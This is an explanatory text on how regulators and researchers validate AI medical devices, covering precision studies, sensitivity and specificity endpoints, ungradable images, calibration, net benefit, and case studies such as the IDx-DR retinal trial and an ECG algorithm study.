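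These controls come from the Paige Prostate decision. Paige's study used three scanners at different locations within one institution, and the FDA accepted it. A new applicant would still be safer using separate laboratories, as in the ArteraAI studies, because slides and staff habits may differ more between institutions.

The invented retinal device would fall under 21 CFR 886.1100, so its maker has to study variation between operators and cameras regardless of the general guidance. None of the three regulations sets a pass mark, so a maker has to propose its own limit and justify it, for example by the share of screened patients who would get different advice if photographed again.

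Makers can use the EP05 standard from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) to measure the precision of tests that produce a number. The usual single-site design is two runs a day for 20 days with two measurements per run, or 80 results per sample. The usual design for several sites is five measurements a day for five days at each of three sites, or 75 results. The analysis separates the sources of variation much as in the worked example. Artera analysed its scores by this standard, but with fewer scans. The FDA's summary describes five replicates on each of five days, which would make 75, but gives the total as 15, and the published percentages fit 15.

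CLSI's EP12 standard covers tests with two possible results. It includes finding the range where repeated tests of the same sample give inconsistent results, from the point where 5% are positive to the point where 95% are. For the retinal device, this range covers mean scores of 0.50 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.42 to 0.58. A maker that knows how many screening patients have scores in this range can estimate how many would get unreliable advice. Paige Prostate's summary lists the 2008 edition of EP12 among its references, and ArteraAI Prostate's lists the 2023 edition.

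### Altered images and new scanners

A team can also test the model without patients by altering stored images and checking whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues mention shifting or rotating the image, changing the light intensity and adding random noise. They expect such changes to affect many models that run on an ordinary smartphone and use its camera, as some skin apps do. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks makers to assess robustness to foreseeable changes in the input where the risk justifies it.

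Altering stored images can show which factor changes a model's output, but not how often this would happen in practice. Suppose the retinal team brightens 1,000 stored photographs by 20% and the advice changes for 30 of the patients. Brightness must be the cause, since nothing else has changed. But the team doesn't know how often a clinic's photographs are 20% too bright, so it can't say how many patients this would affect. With true repeats, brightness, focus and angle vary by realistic amounts, but they vary together, so the team may not be able to tell which of them changed the score.

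The two methods work well together. The team can measure how much the brightness varies among the 120 photographs from its precision study, then adjust the brightness of a much larger set of stored images over the same range. Faults found in the accuracy study can also suggest what to test. Paige Prostate's false alarms on benign slides, for instance, came from blurred areas, pen marks and other artefacts, so the company could add blur or pen marks to clean benign slides and count how many the software then flags.

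Passing a test on artificially altered images may mean little if the developers used the same alterations to augment the training data. A model trained on rotated photographs should handle rotation, but this doesn't show that it can handle photographs taken through a dirty lens. Homeyer and colleagues warn that artificial alterations are based on simplified models of real variation, and reject them as a substitute for real images in test data.

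A new scanner changes colour, sharpness and file compression all at once, in ways that are hard to imitate with software. The maker can scan the same glass slides on both machines and compare the scores, which repeats the measurement with only the scanner changed. This isolates the scanner's effect better than comparing images from different hospitals, as Kömen and colleagues did with foundation models, because patients and staining also differ between hospitals.

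Chen and colleagues also point to deliberate attacks, in which someone changes an image in ways that people can't see but that cause the model to fail completely.

### When a maker may leave the study out

Chen and colleagues list precision as one of the four basic aspects, but the FDA's draft guidance says that "not every diagnostic device needs a precision study". One example in the draft is a device that may harm the patient if used repeatedly, such as one that uses radiation or enters the body. Another is a device used while the patient's condition may be changing, such as a monitor that tracks blood flow in real time, because nobody can measure the same state twice.

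The difference is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues also say that the maker should repeat the procedure on the same patient "when feasible". Both of the FDA's reasons are sound. It would be wrong to give 20 people six CT scans each just to calculate an SD. And a monitor's output may correctly change between two readings of a critically ill patient because the patient's condition has changed.

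But the exception could cover a large part of the market. Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, and many of these read X-rays or CT scans. Their scores can also change with the patient's position, the machine and its settings. The draft's reasons show that some ways of measuring this variation are unethical or impossible, but they don't show that the variation is small. Chen and colleagues therefore have the stronger position, and the draft's exception should apply only to the method of measurement. A maker that can't repeat the measurement on patients should still estimate how much the device's output varies and explain how it made the estimate.

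The exception clearly doesn't cover devices that read photographs of the skin or retina, or tissue slides that a laboratory already has, because taking another picture does little or no harm. The draft doesn't list convenience as a reason either.

Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA accepts repeatability and reproducibility data from phantoms (objects that imitate part of the body), as well as simulated or contrived data. The maker can scan a phantom a hundred times on ten CT machines. But a model trained on patients may respond differently to a phantom, especially one that contains nothing that looks like disease. The maker could also look for patients who had two scans within a short time for medical reasons. These scans show real patients and add no radiation, but doctors may have repeated them because the first was poor or the patient was getting worse, so the differences between them may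 be larger than usual.

For monitors that need periodic recalibration, the FDA suggests a stability study and a change tracking study, which examine how the device responds over time. A maker could also record from two identical sensors on the same patient at the same time. Any difference between their outputs would then come from the sensors or their placement, not from a change in the patient.

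## Measuring accuracy when the answer is yes or no

A device can give the same wrong answer every time, so its maker measures how often it is right in a pivotal study, the main study in the maker's application to the regulator. For a device with only two answers, the primary endpoints, which decide whether the study succeeds, are sensitivity and specificity.

Each endpoint has its own performance goal. In its draft, the FDA asks for a clinical justification of each goal, for example from the literature or earlier studies. The null hypothesis is that the device's true sensitivity is no higher than the goal, and the study succeeds only if the data make this hypothesis implausible.

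### How many patients the study needs

Suppose the goal for sensitivity is 85% and the maker expects 92%, judging from development. The maker accepts a 2.5% risk that a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% will pass (the one-sided type I error). It wants an 80% chance that a device with a true sensitivity of 92% will pass (the power). With *p₀* for the goal and *p₁* for the expected value, the number of diseased patients is approximately

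n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% error and the 80% power. Here the formula gives (0.700 + 0.228)² / 0.07², which rounds up to 176 diseased patients. If one screened patient in ten has the disease, the maker has to screen about 1,760 people on average to find that many. To be 95% sure of finding them, it should plan for nearly 2,000.

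The result depends heavily on the expected value:

| Expected sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | Patients to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 363 | 3,630 |
| 92% | 176 | 1,760 |
| 95% | 79 | 790 |

Assuming a higher sensitivity lets the maker recruit fewer patients, but the study is more likely to fail if the assumption is too high. If the maker plans for a sensitivity of 95% and recruits only 79 diseased patients, but the true sensitivity is 92%, the study has a 39% chance of success.

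### Why the confidence limit has to beat the goal

Suppose the device detects 162 of the 176 diseased patients, or 92.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87.1% to 95.2%. Its lower limit is above 85%, so the device passes.

Comparing the 92.0% itself with the goal would be a much weaker test. A device with a true sensitivity of 83%, below the 85% goal, would still detect at least 85% of 176 patients by luck in about one study out of four. Its lower confidence limit would be above 85% in fewer than one study out of a hundred. For the lower limit to exceed the goal, the device has to detect at least 159 of the 176 patients, or 90.3%.

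This interval uses Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed proportion and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 100%. If a device detects 20 of 20 patients, the simple interval is 100% to 100%, while Wilson's is 84% to 100%. Other methods give slightly different limits, so analysts have to specify one in the analysis plan before anyone sees the data.

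A pass means only that the sensitivity is probably above 85%. A maker can pass a low goal with a mediocre device if the study is large enough, so a buyer learns more from the lower confidence limit than from the pass or fail result.

### Testing the comparator on the same patients

Comparing a device with a goal of 85% doesn't show how well an eye specialist would do with the same photographs. If specialists detected 95% of the diseased patients in an earlier study, the device isn't necessarily worse, because those patients may have had more advanced disease. Testing the device and the specialists on the same patients removes this difference.

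Testing the device and a specialist on the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a specialist reads the photographs of the same 176 diseased patients and detects 155. They both detect 148, the device alone detects 14, and the specialist alone detects 7. The device's sensitivity is 4.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 9.0. If the specialist had obtained the same score on 176 other patients, the interval would run from −2.3 to 10.2.

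If the maker wants to show only that the device is not much worse than the comparator, it sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) compares two ways of reading 45,602 screening cases, one with AI as the second reader and one with people only. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, a difference of 1.2 points (−0.7 to 3.2). Reading with AI easily met the 5-point margin. Both figures would fail a fixed goal of 85%, which shows how much meeting such a goal depends on the difficulty of the cases and the strictness of the reference standard.

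### Ungradable photographs

All 176 patients in the retinal study had gradable photographs. Suppose the study also enrolled 14 diseased patients whose photographs the quality check rejected. If the maker counts them as misses, the device has detected disease in 162 of 190 patients, or 85.3% (79.5% to 89.6%), and fails. Four such patients would have been enough to make it fail.

Chen and colleagues and the FDA draft both compare two imaginary skin devices with the same model, of which A rejects more images than B. With retinal photographs, the comparison might look like this:

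| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients enrolled | 190 | 190 |
| Rejected as ungradable | 14 | 0 |
| Detected | 162 | 168 |
| Sensitivity among gradable patients | 92.0% (87.1% to 95.2%) | 88.4% (83.1% to 92.2%) |
| Result against the 85% goal | Passes | Fails |

Device B detects six more patients and fails, because it attempts 14 photographs that are hard to read. When a device gives no result for photographs like these, statisticians call the results "missing not at random", meaning that they would have differed from the rest.

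Both texts recommend reporting the share of rejected cases and adding a worst-case analysis, which assumes the device would have got every rejected case wrong. They describe this as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the conclusion depends on an assumption. Neither text says the device has to pass it.

The worst case can understate how many diseased patients the clinic refers. If staff refer everyone who gets no result, the 14 diseased patients without one also reach a specialist, and the clinic refers 176 of 190 diseased patients, or 92.6%. However, healthy patients with ungradable photographs also get referrals. The maker should therefore specify what staff do when the device gives no result, and report the accuracy of that whole procedure alongside the worst case.

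### Predictive values and prevalence

The predictive values change with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. For a device with 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 91.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5% | 99.9% |

At a prevalence of one in a hundred, about eleven out of twelve referrals are false alarms. The negative predictive value in the last row is high mostly because 99% of these patients are healthy.

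A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result indicates the presence or absence of disease, without reference to prevalence. It is the share of diseased patients who get that result divided by the share of healthy patients who get it. For "refer", the ratio is 0.92/0.10, or 9.2. For "no referral", it is 0.08/0.90, or 0.09. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. At a prevalence of one in ten, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A "refer" result changes them to 9.2 to 9, which is a probability of 51%.

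Chen and colleagues also calculate a ratio for ungradable cases. Suppose the retinal study enrolled 1,900 people, including the 14 diseased patients without a result:

| Result | Disease | No disease | Risk of disease after the result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer" | 162 | 166 | 49.4% | 8.8 |
| "No referral" | 14 | 1,493 | 0.9% | 0.08 |
| Ungradable | 14 | 51 | 21.5% | 2.5 |
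| Total | 190 | 1,710 | 10.0% (before the test) | |

The ratios for the two ordinary results differ slightly from those above because the denominators now include ungradable patients. In this example, an ungradable photograph doubles a patient's estimated risk of disease, perhaps because cataracts and diabetic eye disease are both more common in older patients. Sending these patients home without follow-up would be a mistake.

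### Several images of each patient

Suppose the maker scores photographs instead of patients. Each of the 176 diseased patients has four photographs, and the device flags 620 of the 704, or 88.1%. Treating the photographs as independent gives an interval from 85.5% to 90.3%, which passes. But if the device misses one photograph of a patient, it is likely to miss the others, so 704 photographs contain less information than 704 patients would.

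The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, estimates the loss of precision when each patient contributes *m* photographs with a correlation of ρ between them. With four photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.6, it is 2.8. The photographs provide about as much information as 251 independent ones, and the interval widens to 83.5% to 91.5%, so the device fails.

The FDA draft also lists the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the correlation. A computer draws 176 patients at random from the study, with repeats allowed, and includes all four of a patient's photographs each time that patient is drawn. It calculates the sensitivity, then repeats the draw several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single photographs instead of patients would again ignore the correlation.

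### Finding the right place

Some devices have to show where the disease is. Suppose a patient has a colon polyp, but the software marks a harmless fold elsewhere. Scored per patient, the result is correct because the patient does have a polyp. *Key Principles of Clinical Validation, Device Approval, and Insurance Coverage Decisions* (Park, Choi and Byeon, 2021) counts it as both a miss and a false positive, because the software has to find the polyp itself.

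Specificity doesn't suit software that marks suspected lesions on an image, since one image can contain several false marks. Park and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity together with the average number of false positives per image or per patient. If 200 patients have 150 polyps between them, and the software marks 135 of these and 60 harmless spots, its sensitivity is 90% at 0.3 false positives per patient. Lowering the threshold for marking a spot raises both sensitivity and the number of false positives. A free-response ROC curve plots sensitivity against the average number of false positives over all thresholds.

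For software that outlines a tumour or organ, the Dice coefficient measures the overlap with the correct outline. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. If the true tumour covers 200 pixels and the software marks 300, with 180 pixels in both, the coefficient is 360/500, or 0.72. The maker has to decide before the study how much overlap counts as a correct detection, because a looser rule raises the measured sensitivity without any change in the software.

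### More than one endpoint

The retinal study has to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. This requirement makes a good device less likely to pass, without making a poor one more likely to. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. In a screening study the loss of power is usually small, because most patients are healthy and the estimate of specificity is very precise. With 1,584 healthy patients, a device with a true specificity of 90% is almost certain to beat a goal of 85%.

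The opposite problem arises when any one of several results counts as success. A device that only equals its goal on five independent endpoints has a 12% chance of passing at least one. The maker can divide the permitted error among the endpoints, allowing 0.5% for each, or test them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The FDA wants the analysis plan to state the method in advance.

### Subgroups

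Besides the overall result, the FDA draft asks for results by subgroup. It lists those that a maker should generally analyse:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity
- disease variables, such as severity or subtype
- the clinical site
- the equipment, such as the brand of camera
- where relevant, the conditions of use (including the user's skill), the device's configuration and other confounding factors.

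If the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the draft calls for enough patients to test that claim statistically. Otherwise, each subgroup needs only a reasonable number of patients for meaningful results.

If 15% of the retinal study's diseased patients are Black, the study has only about 26 Black patients with the disease. To claim that sensitivity exceeds 85% in Black patients, the maker would need 176. Without targeted recruitment, it would have to screen more than 11,000 people to find them.

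The rule is a sensible compromise, but it lets a maker sell a device for all adults without showing that the device meets the goal in any particular group, since "all adults" is not a subgroup claim. Readers also tend to take a non-significant difference between groups as evidence of equality, when the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Subgroup results are often missing altogether. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found 505 authorised devices with a reported clinical performance study, but only 28.7% of these studies had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups.

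### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported the authorisation and became a model for later trials.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in the first half of 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had received laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs, and three readers at a specialist centre graded these by majority vote. IDx funded the trial, but a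 contractor held the locked system and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease. These 319 people included 101 of the 198 diseased patients in the main analysis. Healthy patients from this group might also be unusual, so the plan included a correction to specificity, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%.

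| | Value to beat | Expected value | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The device met both goals. But the paper's abstract gives the endpoints that the device exceeded as 85% and 82.5%, which are the expected values from the sample size calculation. The lower limit for sensitivity is 81.8%, so the device would have failed a goal of 85%. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026), a study of AI for sorting patients' messages, bases its own targets on the trial and repeats the higher figures as the trial's endpoints.

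Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from the main analysis. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 of them, and the device rejected the photographs of the other 33. Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis for the 40, assuming that the device was wrong about each one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (76.7% to 84.2%), still above 75%. They did not do the same for the 33 whose photographs were rejected, of whom 10 had disease. Counting those 10 as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 of 208, or 83.2% (77.5% to 87.6%), so the device would have passed that test too.

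The trial's positive predictive value was 73%, but 24% of the patients analysed had disease. At one in ten it would be about 48%.

The trial did not test a comparator, such as an ophthalmologist's examination, on the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they don't show whether the device was better than an ophthalmologist, or by how much. The trial found no significant effect of race, sex or site on sensitivity, but it had only 198 diseased patients, too few to rule out differences that would matter.

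### What later studies of retinal devices found

Two more autonomous devices, EyeArt and AEYE, have since gone through similar US trials, described in FDA summaries on Innolitics. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites an evaluation of EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive episodes in England's screening programme. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025) covers a pilot study of EyeArt in Oslo. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) covers an AI system at a public health centre in India.

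| Device and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt, US trial | 92.9% to 100%, depending on the cohort | 85.2% to 92.0% |
| AEYE, US trial | 94.7% | 88.6% |
| EyeArt, England | 95.7% | Not given |
| EyeArt, Oslo | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| AI system, India | 78.9% | 98.1% |

These figures don't justify ranking the devices. Innolitics gives an interval of 85.6% to 98.2% for AEYE's sensitivity, which overlaps with IDx-DR's interval even though AEYE's sensitivity looks much higher. AEYE's published percentages are consistent with 54 detections among only 57 diseased patients. Whether a device is accurate enough also depends on the goal. In Oslo, EyeArt exceeded the 80% sensitivity that the British Diabetic Association requires, but its specificity was well below the required 95%.

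The Indian system detected only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the system's quality check accepted nearly all of those 50.

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the device on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Germany. The main problem was that the device rejected the images of 26.1% of patients. Staff could not get an image from another 10.5%, so only 63.4% received a result. Among patients with a result, the sensitivity for severe disease was 94.4% and the specificity 90.5%. Both were lower when the researchers included patients without a result. The device's four-level grade matched the ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of patients with a result, but in only 34.2% of all patients examined. When the grades differed, the device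 usually overestimated the disease.

In the American trial the device gave a result for 96.1% of patients with a reference grade. The study procedures probably explain much of the gap. American staff could retake rejected photographs and, if that failed, widen the pupils with eye drops, which 23.6% of patients needed. The German study allowed neither, to imitate a busy practice without an eye doctor. Among German patients with pupils under 3 mm, only 32% got a result. The German study also included people with known and treated eye disease, whom the American trial excluded. Operator experience mattered too, as a medical student's share of rejected images dropped from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

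Germany is an extreme case, but ungradable images are a problem elsewhere too. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews retinal AI in clinical use and reports ungradable rates of 3% to 24% in several studies. In another study, the AI rejected 36% of images, while the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Published accuracy figures often exclude ungradable images. According to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), an earlier review of AI screening in poorer countries found about 31 studies that had excluded them.

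### A heart study from 2026

The same issue arises outside eye care. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the pivotal study of software that detects a low ejection fraction from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A low ejection fraction means that the heart's main chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The reference standard was an ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days of the ECG.

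The goal was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers expected at least 85% and wanted 90% power, which required 617 patients with the condition. The formula for the retinal study gives the same number if 1.28 replaces 0.84. The researchers didn't know how common the condition would be or how many ECGs the software would reject, so they collected 16,000 records from four US health systems that had not supplied the main training data.

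| | Accepted ECGs (13,960) | All ECGs, rejected ones counted as errors (16,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.5% (82.2% to 86.6%) | 76.5% (74.0% to 78.9%) |
| Specificity | 83.6% (82.9% to 84.2%) | 72.7% (72.0% to 73.4%) |

The software passed under the planned analysis, and the FDA cleared it. Carter and colleagues describe the figures for all 16,000 records as robust, but even the upper limits of both figures are below the study's own goal.

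The worst case is probably too pessimistic here, because 1,719 of the 2,040 rejected ECGs came from machines with a filter setting that the software can't handle. The setting has little to do with how hard the patient's heart is to assess, so the rejected cases may be no more difficult than the others. A hospital whose machines use that setting has a bigger problem than reduced accuracy, since it would get no results from them until someone changed the setting.

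The condition was present in 7.9% of the patients analysed. The positive predictive value was 30.5% and the negative predictive value 98.4%, with positive and negative likelihood ratios of 5.14 and 0.19. Carter and colleagues suggest that the software could help doctors decide which patients don't need an ultrasound scan. But every patient in the study had received a scan in ordinary care, usually because a doctor had a reason to order it. In a population where 1% of people have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 5%.

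Sensitivity and specificity were above 80% at all four sites and did not differ significantly by sex, race or make of ECG machine. They did differ by age, with low sensitivity in patients under 40 and lower specificity in the oldest patients. In patients with a history of heart failure or a heart attack, sensitivity was high but specificity was low, so a positive result is more often false than one would expect from the overall specificity. The predictive value of a positive result was still higher than average in these patients, above 38%, because more than 17% of them had the condition.

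## Validating risk scores and measurements

The retinal device outputs only "refer" or "no referral", but many other devices display a probability of disease or a measured value and leave the decision to a clinician. Sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off don't describe these devices well, because clinicians may act at different levels of risk.

When a model outputs a probability, its maker has to answer three questions. The first is whether patients with the disease get higher probabilities than patients without it (discrimination). The second is whether the probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration), so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. The third is whether decisions based on the probabilities do more good than harm (clinical usefulness).

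### Discrimination

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients the device wrongly flags (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both. Zech and colleagues reported the area under this curve (AUC) for their pneumonia models.

Suppose two diseased patients have risk scores of 0.90 and 0.60, and three healthy patients have scores of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. There are six ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and the diseased patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a programming error divided every score by 100, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest predicted risk would fall from 90% to 0.9%.

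In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They argue that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the AUC with a goal set in advance or with standard care. This comparison can show that a model ranks patients well, but the maker needs other evidence that the probabilities are right.

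For rare diseases, some researchers replace the AUC with the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this because that area depends on prevalence and does not directly count the healthy patients the model correctly clears.

### Calibration

The ADNEX validation included 894 women, and the AUC was 0.91. The predicted probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but 434 women had one. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23, so the model underestimated risk on average. Statisticians call this comparison of averages calibration-in-the-large.

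Correct averages can hide wrong probabilities. In this invented test of a retinal risk score, the predicted total is exactly right:

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 24 | 4% |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 25 | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 25 | 25% |
| 66% | 50 | 33 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The predictions are too extreme, because they are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. A calibration plot shows this by plotting observed risk against predicted risk. The curve for these predictions would start above the diagonal, where perfect predictions lie, and end below it. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve to grouped predictions, because the plot's appearance depends on how the analyst forms the groups.

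Logistic recalibration measures the problem and corrects it. The analyst fits a regression to the validation results:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is *b*. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if predictions are too extreme (a common sign of overfitting) and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. In the example, *a* is about −0.49 and *b* about 0.71, so the correction changes a predicted 66% to 50% and 2% to 3.7%. To test calibration-in-the-large alone, the analyst fixes *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*. In the example, this estimate is zero because the predicted and observed totals match. It was 0.81 for ADNEX.

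Recalibrating ADNEX left its AUC unchanged, because the correction keeps patients in the same order of risk. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved from 0.133 to 0.118. Yet at a threshold of 10%, the share of women classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%. The published percentages imply that the corrected model flagged 13 more women with cancer and 105 more with benign tumours. The share of correct classifications counts missed cases and false alarms equally, although the two are rarely equally bad in medicine.

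The researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same women, which guaranteed a good average fit. A maker that recalibrates its device on the validation data needs to test the corrected version on new patients, as it would after changing the threshold.

### Correcting for prevalence

A model trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients will overestimate risk in a clinic where few people have the disease. Suppose it outputs a probability of 0.80, which is equivalent to odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. The odds of disease in the training set were 1 to 1, but at 10% prevalence they are 1 to 9. Prevalence scaling, as Chen and colleagues call it, multiplies the model's odds by 1/9. This gives odds of 0.44 and a corrected probability of 0.44/1.44, or 0.31. At 2% prevalence, the corrected probability would be 0.075.

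If the retinal device's score was well calibrated on its training set, in which half the cases were diseased, then by the same calculation its cut-off of 0.50 corresponds to a 10% risk in the screening clinic.

The correction assumes that diseased and healthy patients in the clinic each resemble their counterparts in the training set. This assumption fails for diseased patients because the retinal training data contains too few cases of early disease.

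### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge usefulness, the maker has to say how much harm a false positive does compared with the good of a true positive. The decision threshold, *t*, expresses this. Someone who would refer patients at a risk of 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one, and so considers an unnecessary referral one-ninth as harmful as a necessary one is beneficial. Net benefit applies that weight:

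net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At 10% prevalence, a device with 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives true positives in 9.2% of patients and false positives in 9.0%. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.092 − 0.090 × 1/9, or 0.082. This is as good as finding 82 diseased patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The net benefit is zero for referring everyone (0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9) and for referring nobody.

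A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, using the threshold as the cut-off each time:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit of the score | Net benefit of referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 82% | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 92% | 90% | 0.082 | 0 |
| 20% | 84% | 95% | 0.073 | −0.125 |

The score is useful at thresholds where its net benefit curve is above the curves for referring everyone and referring nobody. Poor calibration lowers the curve even if the AUC is high. If the maker forgets to correct for prevalence, a clinician who refers at a displayed risk of 10% is referring patients whose actual risk is as low as 1.2%. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 68% at that cut-off, net benefit falls from 0.082 to 0.067.

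Net benefit also shows that recalibrating ADNEX did no harm. At the 10% threshold, the 13 extra true positives slightly outweighed the 105 extra false positives, so net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

### Objections to decision curves

Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced ovarian surgery. Plotting a curve over that whole range avoids having to choose one value, but if two models' curves cross, the better model depends on whose threshold is used.

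*The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that readers also can't compare one model's net benefit at different thresholds. The table's figures of 0.088 and 0.073 don't show that the score is more useful at 5% than at 20%, because the weight of a false positive changes from 1/19 to 1/4. This makes it hard to summarise a curve in one number. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is in effect a weighted average of rescaled net benefit over all thresholds, including some that no doctor would use. It recommends averaging only over the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%.

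Cost curves are an alternative that also weighs the two kinds of error, but the analyst may pick whichever cut-off gives the lowest cost. For ADNEX, the best cut-off was 6% before recalibration and 15% after, and the cost was the same. A cost curve can therefore make a badly calibrated model look good, which is a serious drawback if clinicians will take the displayed probability literally.

A more fundamental dispute is about uncertainty. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) argues for using the model with the higher expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, also doubt that conventional statistical inference is relevant to net benefit. The FDA draft, by contrast, asks for confidence intervals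 with all performance estimates. The argument against intervals is sound for a hospital that must choose between two models today. But a regulator can also ask for more data, so it needs to know how uncertain the estimate is.

### Risk groups

Since validating a continuous score takes many patients and several analyses, Chen and colleagues recommend a few risk groups as a practical alternative. The maker sets the boundaries during development, if possible from clinical guidelines, and reports the risk and likelihood ratio for each group. Dividing the 1,000 patients behind the decision curve at 5% and 20% gives:

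| Group | Disease | No disease | Risk of disease | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 738 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Middle | 13 | 117 | 10% | 1.0 |
| High | 84 | 45 | 65% | 16.8 |

Patients in the table's low group can probably wait for their next screening, and those in the high group need to see a specialist. A result in the middle group leaves the patient's risk at 10%, the same as before the test, so it does not help decide what to do next.

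Reporting risk scores as groups loses detail, because patients with risks of 6% and 19% can get the same result. Groups work well when a device's result leads to one of two or three distinct actions, but less well when patients and doctors weigh each risk individually.

### Predicting future events

Some devices, such as ArteraAI Prostate, predict events that take years to happen, and some patients leave the study before then. Suppose a device puts 100 patients in its high-risk group. Ten have the event in the first year, and 30 others drop out at the end of that year. Of the 60 who remain, six have the event in the second year.

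Dividing the 16 events by 100 patients gives a risk of 16%, which is too low because it counts the 30 patients who dropped out as event-free for the full two years. Leaving out those 30 gives 16/70, or 23%, which is too high because it discards their event-free first year. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of remaining event-free in each year, 90/100 × 54/60, to get an 81% chance of remaining event-free for two years, so the two-year risk is 19%.

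Chen and colleagues recommend drawing a Kaplan–Meier curve for each risk group. Well-separated curves show discrimination. To check calibration, the maker compares each curve with the group's average predicted risk. A prediction of 30%, for example, is much too high if the curve shows a far lower risk. They also advise testing whether the model adds anything to known risk factors such as age and smoking.

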